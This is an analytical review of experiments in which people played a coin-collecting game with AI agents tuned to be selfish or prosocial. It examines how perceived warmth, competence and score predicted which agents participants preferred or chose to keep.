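Participants rated the selfish agent more than 0.8 points warmer when it was clumsy, and the prosocial agent almost 0.4 points colder. This fits how the agents played, since a clumsy selfish agent takes fewer of the participant's coins and a clumsy prosocial agent sometimes takes one by accident.

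### Which agents people preferred

The order of preference was the same in all three studies. People preferred both prosocial agents to the trembling selfish agent, and their last choice was the steady selfish agent, which was the best at collecting coins.

McKee and colleagues take the agreement between stated and revealed preferences as a sign that people's answers to preference questions are related to the choices they make. That is reasonable for the order in which people prefer the agents. But the stated and revealed preferences came from different groups of people, so the studies can't show how often individuals act on what they say.

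At the end of each study, participants described the agents, often expressing guilt about the prosocial ones and anger at the selfish ones. In Studies 1 and 2, they remembered about four fifths of the agents well enough to describe them. In Study 3, where each participant had only one agent to remember, 94% of participants could describe it. The researchers scored the descriptions with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is. In every study, people wrote more positively about agents they had rated as warmer, with each extra point of warmth associated with a VADER score 0.12 to 0.14 higher. An extra point of competence was associated with a score only 0.04 higher in Studies 2 and 3, and was not significantly associated with the score in Study 1.

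### Predicting preferences from identity, score and impressions

The researchers next tested how well different kinds of information predicted a participant's preference. For each study they fitted three statistical models, one using only the identity of the agents, one using only the participant's score, and one using only the ratings of warmth and competence. In Studies 1 and 2, where participants compared two agents, the second and third models used the differences in score and ratings between the two.

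To rank the models, they used the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

L is the likelihood, or how probable the observed preferences are according to the model, and k is the number of quantities the researchers estimated from the data. Better predictions raise L and so lower the AIC. The 2k term penalizes complexity, because a model with more adjustable quantities will fit any data more closely, including the random noise. The model with the lowest AIC is the best by this measure.

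An AIC is meaningful only when compared with the AICs of other models of the same data. If two models' AICs differ by 10, the model with the higher AIC is exp(−5), or about 1/150, times as likely as the other to be the closer approximation to the process that generated the data.

The researchers also reported R², roughly the share of the variation in preferences that a model accounts for. They had to use a different version of R² for Study 3 because its outcome was a choice between two options, so the Study 3 values are not comparable with those of the other studies.

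| Information used | Study 1: AIC | Study 1: R² | Study 2: AIC | Study 2: R² | Study 3: AIC | Study 3: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agents | 1661.9 | 0.362 | 1608.7 | 0.403 | 372.5 | 0.188 |
| Participant's score | 1697.2 | 0.363 | 2049.4 | 0.214 | 390.5 | 0.101 |
| Warmth and competence ratings | 1611.2 | 0.436 | 1510.4 | 0.496 | 356.2 | 0.242 |

The ratings gave the best predictions in all three studies. The gap between the ratings and the score was smallest in Study 3, at 34.3, which is far too large for the complexity penalty or chance alone to explain.

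In Studies 1 and 2, participants also preferred agents with which they had earned more points, and in Study 3 they were more likely to keep such an agent. Score accounted for as much of the variation in preference as the agents' identity did in Study 1. It was a much weaker predictor in Study 2, perhaps because the shifted rules also give participants points when an agent collects coins.

More surprisingly, the ratings predicted people's preferences better than the agents' identity did. The identity model captures any quality that makes people in general prefer one agent to another, but unlike the ratings, it can't capture disagreements between participants who met the same agents. When two people disagreed about how warm an agent was, the one who found it warmer tended to like it more. Some of this agreement is expected, since the same person gave both the rating and the preference within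 a short time.

### Comparing warmth, score and competence

The AIC shows which set of information predicts best, but not how much each part matters, so the researchers also used odds ratios. In Study 3, the odds of keeping an agent are the probability of choosing to play with it again divided by the probability of choosing to play alone. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when a predictor rises by one unit. A ratio of 1 means the predictor makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fall as the predictor rises.

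In Study 3, the odds ratio for warmth was 2.10. A participant with a 50% chance of keeping an agent rather than playing alone would have a 68% chance of keeping it if they had rated it one point warmer.

In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers converted participants' answers on a five-point preference scale to a number from 0 to 1, with "no preference" at 0.5 and "prefer A" at 0.75. The odds ratio for warmth in Study 1 was 2.23, so if a participant rated co-player A one point warmer than B, their answer would move from 0.5 to 0.69, most of the way to "prefer A".

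The odds ratios for score were much smaller, at 1.12 in Study 1 and 1.06 in Studies 2 and 3, when score was the only predictor. But these ratios are per game point, which is a small unit. A participant earns 3 game points from a single coin under the shifted rules, whereas one point of warmth is a quarter of the rating scale. Per ten game points, the ratio of 1.06 becomes 1.79 (1.06 to the tenth power). At 1.06 per point, a difference of about 13 game points changes the odds as much as one point of warmth.

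In the score model for Study 3, a participant who earned 20 points in the first round had an estimated one-in-three chance of keeping the agent, and one who earned 40 had about a 60% chance. The chance reached 50% at around 31 points.

To make the predictors comparable, McKee and colleagues divided each by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied, and put all three into one model. Each odds ratio shows how the odds change when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

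| Predictor | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.02 (2.54–3.60) | 5.56 (4.74–6.74) | 2.27 (1.65–3.16) |
| Participant's score | 2.13 (1.82–2.50) | 1.50 (1.31–1.71) | 1.47 (1.09–1.98) |
| Competence | 0.85 (0.75–0.96) | 0.80 (0.70–0.91) | Not significant |

Warmth had the largest effect on participants' preferences in each study, and score also had a significant independent effect. Among participants who earned the same number of points, those who found the agent warmer were more likely to prefer it. Participants who earned more points were also more likely to prefer the agent than others who found it equally warm.

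How much more warmth matters than score is less certain. The difference is very large in Study 2, but the two confidence intervals nearly overlap in Study 1 and do overlap in Study 3. Starting from even odds in Study 3, a one-standard-deviation increase in warmth would raise the chance of keeping the agent to 69%, while the same increase in score would raise it to 60%. The evidence that warmth matters more than score is therefore weakest in the only study where participants made a real choice. That study had the most participants, but each made only one choice, whereas each participant in the other studies gave six preferences.

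The standardised comparison also depends on how much each predictor varied among these particular agents, which were designed to differ sharply in how they treated the participant's coins. With four prosocial agents of very different skill, warmth would probably have varied less and score might have mattered more. McKee and colleagues suggest training agents with a wider range of settings to see whether the pattern holds.

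The researchers' first hypothesis was that people would prefer agents they saw as warm and competent. People preferred agents they saw as warmer in all three studies, but the result for competence went against the hypothesis. In Studies 1 and 2, where people stated a preference, they slightly preferred agents they saw as less competent, possibly because they took selfishness for skill. In Study 3, competence made no detectable difference. The researchers nevertheless count the hypothesis as supported because social perception predicted preferences. They also write that participants "consistently favored" agents that seemed warmer and, to a smaller extent, less competent, though Study 3 does not support the claim about competence.

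## What are people judging when they call an agent warm or competent?

In two of the three Coins studies, people slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent, even though people normally want a competent partner. The explanation depends on what people mean by "warm" and "competent" when they rate an agent.

### Intentions and abilities

Warmth (perceived intentions) and competence (perceived ability) come from the stereotype content model, a theory of prejudice that the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues set out in 1999 and 2002. According to the theory, stereotypes of social groups are often mixed. Many people think of the elderly as warm but not very competent, for example, and of the rich as competent but cold.

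The theory also predicts what produces each judgement. Perceived warmth depends on how closely two parties' interests align, so allies seem warm and competitors cold. Perceived competence depends on status, because people tend to assume that those in high positions got there through ability. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) applied these predictions to machines in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*.

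In Coins, the SVO angle determines how much an agent gains when the participant does, so a participant who rates an agent's warmth is in effect guessing its angle. Competence is harder to judge because the agents have no status, and nobody can tell how well an agent is carrying out its intentions without knowing them. An agent that walks past a coin may have decided to leave it or failed to go after it. One participant in the Coins study by McKee and colleagues described a co-player as "almost too cautious in going after coins".

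### Which judgement matters more

Many psychologists think that warmth takes priority over competence. One reason is that naively trusting someone with bad intentions can have severe consequences, as *A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust* (Kulms and Kopp, 2018) points out. The paper adds that people lose a reputation for warmth more easily than one for competence, and find it harder to win back. Earlier research cited by McKee and colleagues found that people process information about warmth sooner, and that descriptions of social groups contain more of it.

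An experiment in Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, shows how much intentions can dominate an impression. The researchers gave 99 students 128 two-adjective descriptions of imaginary people, such as "honest" and "unskillful". On average, the students had a positive impression of moral people and a negative impression of immoral ones, whatever the other adjective was, though competence did make these impressions better or worse.

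However, Landy and colleagues were studying morality, which they consider distinct from warmth because "warmth" mixes up morality (being honest or fair) with sociability (being friendly or outgoing). They asked 507 people to rate six people they knew, including someone they liked and someone they disliked, on 18 traits. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of traits whose ratings rise and fall together. Three groups fitted the ratings much better than two. Morality had an average correlation of 0.53 with competence but only 0.30 with sociability, and when the researchers allowed only two groups, the morality traits tended to be grouped with competence. A second sample of 414 people also produced three groups.

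These results are hard to reconcile with a theory that has only two dimensions. Some psychologists distinguish morality from sociability but treat both as parts of warmth. Landy and colleagues reply that morality indicates what someone's goals are, whereas sociability indicates how easily they can recruit allies, which makes sociability more like an ability.

The dispute matters less for Coins than one might expect, because the warmth score there is probably closer to a judgement of morality than of friendliness. The score averages "warm", which Landy and colleagues class as a sociability trait, with "well-intentioned", which is about intentions. In three studies where people rated AI systems mostly from descriptions or general knowledge, the reliability figures that McKee and colleagues report imply a correlation of only 0.46 to 0.49 between the two words. In Coins it was at least 0.74,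 although the agents there differed sharply in behaviour, which would itself raise the correlation. An agent in Coins also can't smile or make conversation, so the main evidence of its warmth is how it treats the participant's coins.

### Nine studies of AI systems

McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 3,300 US residents online to find out whether people judge AI systems the way they judge each other, and what makes a system seem warm or competent.

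| Study | Participants | What participants did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Rated whether AI systems and ordinary tools have intentions and "a mind of their own" | Higher ratings for AI systems |
| 2 | 30 | Imagined using each system or tool | Similar gratitude, but more inclined to thank AI systems |
| 3 | 30 | Judged someone else who thanked each one | Found it more appropriate to thank AI systems |
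| 4 | 99 | Described 14 systems, such as Siri and AlphaGo | 10.7% of content about competence, 9.4% about warmth |
| 5 | 113 | Described AI used in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition | 11.5% about competence, 8.5% about warmth |
| 6 | 154 | Rated 15 systems | Shared interests went with warmth; status and autonomy went with competence |
| 7 | 901 | Read about a fictional AI with a helpful or a different goal | The helpful goal slightly raised perceived shared interests, which went with warmth |
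| 8 | 903 | Read about a fictional AI that waited for prompts or acted by itself | Acting by itself raised perceived autonomy, which went with competence |
| 9 | 1,040 | Played two rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a trained agent | Aligned rewards raised warmth; acting unprompted raised competence |

Study 6 fits the theory well. Participants rated game-playing systems and virtual assistants about equally competent (3.65 and 3.68 out of 5), but rated the assistants, which exist to help their users, warmer (3.11 versus 2.66).

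The evidence from Study 7 is weaker. Describing an AI as rewarded for helping people raised perceived shared interests from 3.15 to 3.31, which in turn raised warmth by only about 0.09 points. Perceived shared interests were strongly associated with warmth, but the researchers seem to have measured them by asking how "good for society" the system was. That is close in meaning to "well-intentioned", which is half of the warmth score, so some of the association may come from people answering much the same question twice.

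Study 9 is the most relevant to Coins because participants played for money with agents that had different SVO angles (0°, 45° and 90°). In each round, both players received ten tokens and could give away any number of them. Each token a player gave away became five for the other player, so

r_self = 10 − c_self + 5 × c_other,

where c is the number of tokens a player gives away. Keeping everything is always best for oneself, but two players who both do so get 10 tokens each, whereas two who give everything away get 50 each.

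Participants read a description of the agent's incentives before playing. They first rated the agent after making their own choice but before learning what it had given them. The average warmth rating was 2.26 for the agent whose reward was least aligned with theirs, 2.80 for the middle one and 3.08 for the most aligned one, so the description was enough to make an agent seem warmer or colder. Alignment accounted for 9% of the variation in these first warmth ratings and about 31% after two rounds, when participants had seen the agent's choices.

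McKee and colleagues varied autonomy by having half of the participants click a button to prompt the agent, while the other half saw it begin by itself. The button did not change how the agent played, but participants rated the unprompted agents as more competent (3.68 against 3.36). The researchers describe autonomous systems as operating independently of human oversight, but their experiments tested a narrower form of autonomy, in which a system acts without waiting for a prompt.

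The studies also complicate the claim that warmth takes priority. In Studies 4 and 5, people wrote more about competence than about warmth, the reverse of what researchers usually find for human groups. But how much people write about a quality may not reflect how much it influences their choices. In the first round of Study 9, participants who rated the agent as warmer gave it more tokens, while competence ratings had no detectable association with giving. In the second round, higher ratings of both qualities were associated with larger gifts, warmth more strongly than competence. However, participants rated the agent after making these choices, so some may have rated it as warm because they had just been generous to it.

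### Separating selfishness from skill

In most games, a player who does badly for their partner may be either unwilling or unable to do better. Philipp Kulms, Stefan Kopp and a colleague designed a cooperative version of Tetris that separates unwillingness from inability. A person and an agent take turns placing blocks in a shared space, and both get a bonus if they complete enough rows. Each round has one T-shaped block and one U-shaped block. The U-block is harder to place but earns twice as many points for whoever places it. The person recommends a block to the agent, which takes one and leaves the other. The agent shows selfishness by insisting on the U-block and skill by placing its blocks well.

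*Can't Do or Won't Do?* (Kulms, Mattar and Kopp, 2016) reports the earlier of two experiments, which had 77 participants. Participants found skilled agents more competent than agents that placed blocks at random, but they also found uncooperative agents more competent than cooperative ones. A random agent that always took the valuable block seemed nearly as competent as the skilled agents, although it played much worse. Kulms and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the agent was acting on purpose and gave it credit for getting what it wanted.

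Kulms and Kopp then ran a similar experiment with 80 German students. After the puzzle, the students played a game in which they could give tokens to the agent, and the researchers measured trust by how many tokens each student gave. The warmth and competence scores in the table are standardised, so 0 is the average.

| Agent | Warmth | Competence | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselfish, skilled | 1.14 | 0.60 | 4.00 |
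| Unselfish, unskilled | −0.33 | −0.61 | 2.45 |
| Selfish, skilled | −0.20 | 0.32 | 2.50 |
| Selfish, unskilled | −0.62 | −0.30 | 2.10 |

This time, selfishness had no significant effect on perceived competence. The selfish unskilled agent scored 0.31 higher than the unselfish unskilled one, but with about 20 people per agent, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The unskilled agent was also worse than before. It chose the worst available position for every block and made the joint goal impossible to reach, so people were unlikely to mistake it for a capable player.

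Participants saw skilled agents as warmer and more trustworthy, as well as more competent. In this game, an agent that plays badly makes its partner lose the shared bonus, so people may well doubt its intentions. Even the selfish agent earned slightly more trust when it was skilled. A selfish agent in the puzzle gets 10 of the 15 points in each round however well it places its blocks, so it doesn't take more from its partner by being skilled. In Coins, by contrast, a selfish agent that moves efficiently reaches more of the participant's coins.

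### Why competence counted against agents in Coins

The competence penalty is small. In Study 2 of the Coins paper, an extra point of competence moved a participant's answer from the middle of the preference scale (0.50) to about 0.45. The penalty also explains little of why people liked the steady selfish agent least. Given the ratings estimated earlier for each agent, the model based on impressions predicts an answer of about 0.29 when participants compare the steady selfish agent with the trembling one. Without the penalty it would predict 0.31, so nearly all of the difference between the two agents comes from warmth.

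The penalty still needs explaining, and McKee and colleagues mention the possibility that people see incompetent partners as especially warm. But the statistical model already includes warmth, so the penalty applies between agents that seem equally warm. Nor did participants find clumsiness endearing in general, since trembling made the prosocial agent seem colder. (The estimates for Study 1, about 0.6 points warmer for the selfish agent and 0.2 points colder for the prosocial one, follow the same pattern as those for Study 2.)

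People may also see skill in a selfish player as a threat. Landy and colleagues had 640 people read short stories about characters with moral or immoral goals. Greater competence improved impressions of moral characters by 1.63 standard deviations, but of immoral characters by only 0.14, partly because readers expected competent characters to succeed. When the researchers asked about imaginary acquaintances, people wanted the moral ones to be competent and the immoral ones to be incompetent, according to Chicago Booth's *Morality*, a summary of the research.

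In the stories, competence barely improved people's impression of a bad person, but it did not make the impression worse. An earlier study by Bogdan Wojciszke and colleagues did find that people thought worst of immoral characters who were competent. Landy and colleagues object that the competent characters in that study also succeeded, so readers may have been reacting to the harm done. Coins has the same problem, because a selfish agent that moves well also takes more coins. The penalty for competence in selfish agents remained when McKee and colleagues controlled for the participant's score, which suggests that points already lost do not fully explain it. But the score from one minute of play is only a rough guide to how much harm an agent is likely to do.

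If skill is a threat only in selfish agents, competence should count against cold agents and in favour of warm ones. McKee and colleagues did not test this. Their models estimate one effect of competence for all agents, which could hide two larger, opposite effects, even in Study 3, where competence seemed to make no difference.

The penalty could also arise because people mistake selfishness for skill. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 rated selfish agents as more competent than prosocial ones. If competence ratings partly reflect selfishness that warmth ratings miss, then when two agents seem equally warm, the one that seems more competent is probably more selfish. People would then like it less for its selfishness, and might not mind skill at all.

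The 2016 puzzle experiment supports this explanation, since participants credited an inept but selfish agent with competence. The 2018 experiment does not clearly support it, and research on how people judge each other suggests the opposite. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2019) found in six studies with 1,567 participants that people judged others as less competent when they behaved immorally, including by acting selfishly in economic games. But in Coins, a selfish agent visibly collects more coins, while a prosocial one may seem to miss easy chances.

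McKee and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have encouraged this mistake by making the game seem competitive. Participants practised by collecting coins alone, and each point earned them money, so they may have come to think that a good player takes a lot of coins. This would explain why people read selfishness as skill. But there are signs that participants were not simply trying to win. Many felt guilty about taking coins from prosocial agents, and the screen showed only the last three pickups, not a running score. The instructions were much the same in all three studies, so only a new experiment that varied them could show how much they mattered.

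Of the remaining explanations, the idea that people mistook selfishness for skill fits the published results slightly better than the threat explanation does. Both the penalty and a clear tendency to rate selfish agents as more competent appeared in Studies 1 and 2, and neither was statistically significant in Study 3. This evidence is thin because Study 3 also had less data on each participant. Two further analyses of the existing data could help. One would let the effect of competence vary with warmth, to see whether competence counts against agents only when they seem cold. The other would add the agents' identities to the model based on impressions, to control for which agents were selfish. If people were penalising selfishness they had mistaken for skill, most of the penalty should then disappear.

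## Why did perceived warmth predict the choice better than the score?

In all three Coins studies, ratings of warmth and competence predicted people's preferences better than the points they had earned, and warmth contributed more than competence. People who cared only about money could have produced the same result, because the score from one minute of play is a poor predictor of the score in the next. The result therefore doesn't show that people care more about an agent's intentions than about money. The screen design and the timing of the questions may also have favoured the ratings.

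### How much of a score is luck

A participant's score depends on how the agent behaves, how quickly the participant moves, and how many coins of each colour happen to appear. An average of about 18 coins appear per round, with a standard deviation of about 4.

To see how much this matters, suppose the players collect every coin. With a prosocial agent, each player takes only coins of their own colour. With a selfish agent, each player takes half the coins, whatever their colour. The table gives the participant's average score in each case and how much it would vary through luck alone.

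| Agent | Original rules: average | Original rules: standard deviation | Shifted rules: average | Shifted rules: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 9 | 3.0 | 45 | 10.8 |
| Selfish | 0 | 5.2 | 36 | 9.9 |

People score an average of 9 points more with the prosocial agent under either set of rules, but luck matters far more under the shifted rules. Someone who played one round with each agent would score higher with the prosocial one about 93% of the time under the original rules, but only about 73% under the shifted ones.

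Perceived warmth predicted the choice better than the score did because the shift adds 2 points to a participant's score for every coin that either player picks up. The total number of coins depends largely on chance and is weak evidence of how the agent treats its partner.

This probably explains why the score predicted preferences much less well in Study 2 than in Study 1. Another possible explanation is that people felt the harm less when it was a missed gain instead of a loss.

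However, people judged the selfish agents about as harshly in both studies. McKee and colleagues report average warmth ratings of 1.75 for selfish agents and 3.52 for prosocial ones in Study 1, and nearly the same ratings in Study 2. The agents' identity also predicted preferences at least as well in Study 2 as in Study 1. People seem to have minded selfishness about as much in Study 2, but their scores reflected it less clearly.

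### Learning what a partner is like

A frozen agent keeps the same policy, so a participant who wanted to earn more would benefit from paying attention to how the agent behaved and giving less weight to a lucky or unlucky score.

*Instrumental learning of traits versus rewards* (Hackel, Doll and Amodio, 2015) tested whether people can learn about a partner's generosity separately from the rewards the partner provides. Participants relied on both generosity and rewards, but more on generosity when they chose partners in a new situation.

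Bradshaw and McGettigan (2021), in *Instrumental learning in social interactions*, repeated the task online. Participants chose between partners who each had a pool of points and gave away part of it. The four partners were designed so that their generosity was not correlated with the reward they gave.

| Partner | Average share given | Average points given | Average pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stingy, high reward | 20% | 20 | 100 |
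| Generous, low reward | 40% | 10 | 25 |
| Generous, high reward | 40% | 20 | 50 |
| Stingy, low reward | 20% | 10 | 50 |

In the first 72 choices, participants saw after each choice how many points the partner had given and out of how many. In the next 120, they saw the size of each partner's pool before choosing, but did not see what they received. The best estimate of a partner's gift in these later choices is its usual share multiplied by its current pool, regardless of how many points it gave before. If two partners each have 50 points, one who earlier gave 20 out of 100 will probably give about 10, and one who gave 10 out of 25 will probably give about 20.

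In the version with pictures, the researchers told about half of the 94 participants that their partners were people, represented by faces, and told the rest that their partners were slot machines. Across both groups, a difference of one standard deviation in past generosity multiplied the odds of choosing the more generous partner by 1.62. The same difference in past reward multiplied the odds of choosing the partner with the higher reward by 1.25, although past reward was no longer useful information. People thus gave the most weight to the information that would earn them the most.

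Generosity influenced choices more when the partners were supposedly human than when they were slot machines, even though it predicted what they would pay equally well in both cases. People may look for a stable character more readily in something they think has intentions. An agent in Coins falls somewhere between a person and a slot machine, and the strong effect of warmth suggests that participants treated it at least partly like a person.

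The result also depends on how the partners are presented. When Bradshaw and McGettigan replaced the pictures with voices and tones, past generosity had no detectable effect on the choices of 96 participants, and past reward had only a very small one. The participants still said afterwards that they liked the more generous partners better. People therefore don't always choose the partners they say they like, which is a reason to be careful about substituting stated preferences for choices.

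### Why intentions might be the better forecast

Psychologists often argue that warmth takes priority because a partner's intentions affect us more than their abilities do. Eisenbruch and Krasnow (2022), in *Why Warmth Matters More Than Competence*, argue instead that our ancestors' potential partners differed more from one another in warmth than in competence, and that a given partner's competence changed more over time than their warmth did. For example, a skilled hunter might fall ill, but a generous one would probably stay generous. On this account, warmth was the better predictor of a relationship's benefits, even if the two qualities mattered equally at any one moment. They support their argument with a review of anthropological research and with computer simulations.

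Only half of this argument applies directly to Coins. The agents differed more in warmth than in competence, but neither quality changed over time, because the researchers fixed both the SVO angle and the probability of trembling. Participants therefore had as much reason to expect stable competence as stable warmth.

People seem to pay more attention to a trait when potential partners differ more in it. *People prefer generous partners over wealthy ones, unless wealth is highly unequal* (Hedrih, 2026) reports two experiments by Yuta Kawamura and Pat Barclay. Participants saw how 20 potential partners had shared money, then chose whether to learn a new partner's wealth or generosity. In the first experiment, 82% asked about generosity when the earlier partners had differed mainly in generosity, but only 55% did when they had differed mainly in wealth. In the second, the figures were 90% and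 61%, compared with 87% in a control group that had seen no earlier partners. The choices in these experiments were hypothetical.

The control group is the closest match to Study 3, in which each participant met only one agent and could not see how agents differed. The agent's perceived warmth still predicted whether the participant would keep it. This suggests that participants did not need to compare several agents to notice that warmth varied more. It also fits the default interest in generosity that Kawamura and Barclay found.

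The type of task also affects which partners people prefer. *Task affordances affect partner preferences* (Matej Hrkalovic, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a social dilemma with a task in which partners had the same interests and needed intelligence to succeed, in four studies with 1,021 participants. People strongly preferred warm partners overall, but they put more weight on trustworthiness in the dilemma and on competence in the other task. Coins is a social dilemma, so participants had good reason to care about warmth. They might have chosen differently in a game where the main danger was a partner's incompetence.

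This research makes it plausible that participants used warmth to predict how an agent would treat them. The published analyses of Coins do not test this, but the existing data would allow it. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 met each agent three times, so researchers could check whether the warmth rating from the first meeting predicts the participant's score in the second meeting better than their first score does. If it does not, participants who wanted more points would have had little reason to rely on their impressions.

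### What an agent was worth compared with playing alone

In Study 3, participants chose between keeping their agent and playing alone. To earn as much as possible, they needed to know how many more points they would get with the agent than without it. They had not observed this difference, because they had played alone only during a short practice, in a room of 5 by 7 cells, before the instructions about coin colours.

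One can estimate the difference from the rules. The estimates in the table are for a game in which 18 coins appear, half of them match the participant's colour and the players collect every coin.

| Second round | Who collects the coins | Participant's points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Participant takes all 18 | 18 × 3 = 54 |
| With a prosocial agent | Each takes the 9 of their own colour | 9 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 45 |
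| With a selfish agent | Each takes 9, regardless of colour | 9 × 3 + 4.5 × 2 + 4.5 × 0 = 36 |

A perfect player would earn most by playing alone. A participant who would reach fewer than 83% of the coins alone (45 ÷ 54) would do better with the prosocial agent, and one who would reach fewer than 67% would do better even with the selfish agent, because under the shifted rules an agent can take coins from the participant but can never reduce their score. Under the original rules, the totals would have been 18 alone, 9 with the prosocial agent and 0 with the selfish agent, so playing with a selfish agent would have earned nothing on average.

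Real players missed some coins. If pairs in Study 3 collected about 14 coins between them, as pairs in Study 2 seem to have done, a participant would earn about 34 points with a prosocial agent and 27 with a selfish one. Someone who would collect 10 coins alone, for 30 points, would gain 4 points by keeping the prosocial agent and lose 3 by keeping the selfish one. These estimates look realistic, because Study 3's average bonus of $1.25 over two rounds comes to about 31 points a round if it paid 2 cents a point, as Study 2 did.

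The number of coins people would collect alone is harder to estimate. Two random cells in the room are about 7 steps apart on average, and a new coin appears about every 17 steps, so a player who never hesitated could collect nearly all of them. But the game ran at five steps a second, and many participants were probably slower than that. The financial incentive may therefore have depended on speed, with fast participants better off refusing every agent and slow ones better off accepting any of them.

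A participant's first score is therefore a misleading guide to whether they should keep the agent. For example, two people might each play with a prosocial agent that collects all nine coins of its own colour. The fast player catches all nine of theirs and scores 45, while the slow player catches three and scores 27. If each caught the same share of the coins when playing alone, the fast player would earn 54 and the slow player 18. The fast player would lose 9 points by keeping the agent, and the slow player would gain 9 despite having the lower first score.

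By contrast, an agent's selfishness is always a reason not to keep it. In the estimate above, a selfish agent is worth 9 points less than a prosocial one to any participant who fits the assumptions, whatever their speed. Perceived warmth reflects selfishness fairly well, so it could predict the choices of entirely self-interested participants better than their scores do.

People with higher scores were more likely to keep their agent, presumably because the score also reflected how the agent had treated them. They may also have reasoned that a good round was worth repeating. The comparison with playing alone can explain why warmth had a larger effect than score in Study 3, but not in Studies 1 and 2, where participants compared agents with each other and the same pattern appeared.

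### What participants could see

The computer recorded every point, but the screen showed only the last three pickups. Participants who wanted to know how many points they had earned would have had to keep count in their heads while steering around the room.

The analysis compared an exact score that participants had not seen with a judgement they had just made. If people act on a rough impression of their score, the exact score will predict their choices less well than that impression would. The studies may therefore understate how much people care about points. A fairer test would have been to have participants guess how many points they had earned with each agent, and then compare how well those guesses and the warmth ratings predicted their choices.

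Hiding the score can explain at most part of the result, because the score predicted preferences much better in Study 1 than in Study 2, even though the screen was the same in both. Under the original rules, the score followed the agent's behaviour so closely that people who reacted only to the behaviour would also have seemed to react to their points. A later experiment, in which people and agents intercepted moving targets, did display scores.

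### Wanting to be treated well

People may also value good treatment for its own sake. Some of the comments that McKee and colleagues collected are hard to read as calculations about money. One participant felt "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent and wanted to delete it from the game, but added that both players could have benefited by collecting their own colours. Another said that a prosocial agent had been "too nice" and that they had tried not to take many points from it.

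The preferences in Studies 1 and 2 are also slightly easier to explain this way. Nothing depended on participants' answers, so they had no financial reason to predict how an agent would behave in future. But they may have answered by imagining which agent they would rather play with again, and then their predictions would still matter.

Experiments with human partners can separate the two motives by telling people how much they are likely to earn with each partner. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay found that people often preferred a fair partner to a wealthy one, even when they could expect to earn more with the wealthy one. The preference was strongest when a partner's wealth was likely to change, as one would expect if people choose fair partners partly because fairness is more reliable than wealth. But according to The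 Conversation's *Does it really pay to be generous?*, most participants chose a poor but fair partner over a rich but stingy one even when wealth could not change, so at least some of them seem to have been willing to give up money for fairness.

It is less clear that people would give up earnings for fair treatment from a machine. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* compared different ways of handling a machine's earnings in an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants showed much stronger social preferences and more reciprocity when they knew that a human would receive the machine's payoff, and only weak social preferences when they did not know where the money went. The agents in Coins earned points, but McKee and colleagues do not describe anybody receiving money for those points.

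This weakens the argument from human partners but does not refute it. The experiment on machine payoffs measured how people treat machines, but someone who does not care what happens to a machine may still resent it for taking their coins. The angry comments suggest that some participants resented the machine.

A related motive is reputation. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) observe that people sometimes choose a more willing partner over an able one, and *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation* notes that choosing a warm partner can improve one's own reputation. Reputation could have played only a small part in Coins, because no other player saw the choice. Participants might still have wanted to look good to the researchers, or have followed a habit formed with other people.

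### Ratings and choices from the same person

The same person rated the agent and, moments later, stated a preference or made a choice. A good mood might have led someone both to rate the agent as warm and to keep it. Or they might have called the agent "well-intentioned" because they already liked it, an error psychologists call a halo effect. The ratings could even have influenced the choice, since answering four questions about an agent's character may lead people to think about character when they decide.

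This matters for one of the more striking results, that the ratings predicted preferences better than the agents' identity did. The ratings must have captured differences between participants, or between rounds with the same agent, that its identity leaves out. (In Studies 1 and 2, a little of the advantage came from simplicity. The identity model had 12 adjustable quantities, because it treated "A then B" and "B then A" as different pairs, and the ratings model had three. The AIC penalty for the other nine is 18 points, out of a lead of 51 in Study 1 and 98 in Study 2.)

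Such differences could be real. A selfish agent that starts on the far side of the room will take fewer of the participant's coins, and a trembling agent makes different random moves each time. Participants who saw the same behaviour may also have interpreted it differently and acted on their interpretations. But moods and halo effects would also make the ratings predict the choice better than the agent's identity does. The result therefore shows that warmth ratings contain information about the choice that the SVO angle doesn't, but not that people chose an agent because they judged it to be warm.

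Participants played with randomly assigned agents, so the agents' behaviour must have caused the average differences in how much people liked them. A passing mood cannot explain why people preferred prosocial agents to selfish ones. The behaviour may have affected preferences by making some agents seem warmer, or it may have affected warmth ratings and preferences separately.

Some of the data count against a general halo effect, in which people rate the agents they like highly on everything. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 preferred the prosocial agents but rated the selfish ones as more competent, so they evidently distinguished warmth from competence. A lasting good mood or a habit of giving high ratings also cannot explain much in these two studies, because the models used the difference between one person's ratings of two agents. Either could have affected the results of Study 3, where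 each participant rated only one agent.

A halo effect on warmth alone is harder to rule out. "Warm" is close in meaning to "likeable", so people who already like an agent may call it warm.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would show participants their score and vary it independently of the agent's behaviour, as Hackel and colleagues did with generosity and reward. In Coins, the researchers could vary the score by changing how often coins appear. Under the assumptions above, a participant earns an average of 2.5 points per coin with a prosocial agent and 2 with a selfish one. The following design uses these averages.

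| Agent | Average number of coins | Participant's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 12 | 30 |
| Selfish | 15 | 30 |
| Prosocial | 18 | 45 |
| Selfish | 22.5 | 45 |

Participants would first play a full round alone and see that score too, so they knew what they would be giving up. Before they chose, the researchers would tell them that the next round would have 18 coins on average, whatever they decided. A high score earned because coins were plentiful would then be no reason to keep an agent. If the displayed score still had a large effect, people would be repeating whatever had gone well, and the weak effect of score in the original studies would be partly due to the score being hidden.

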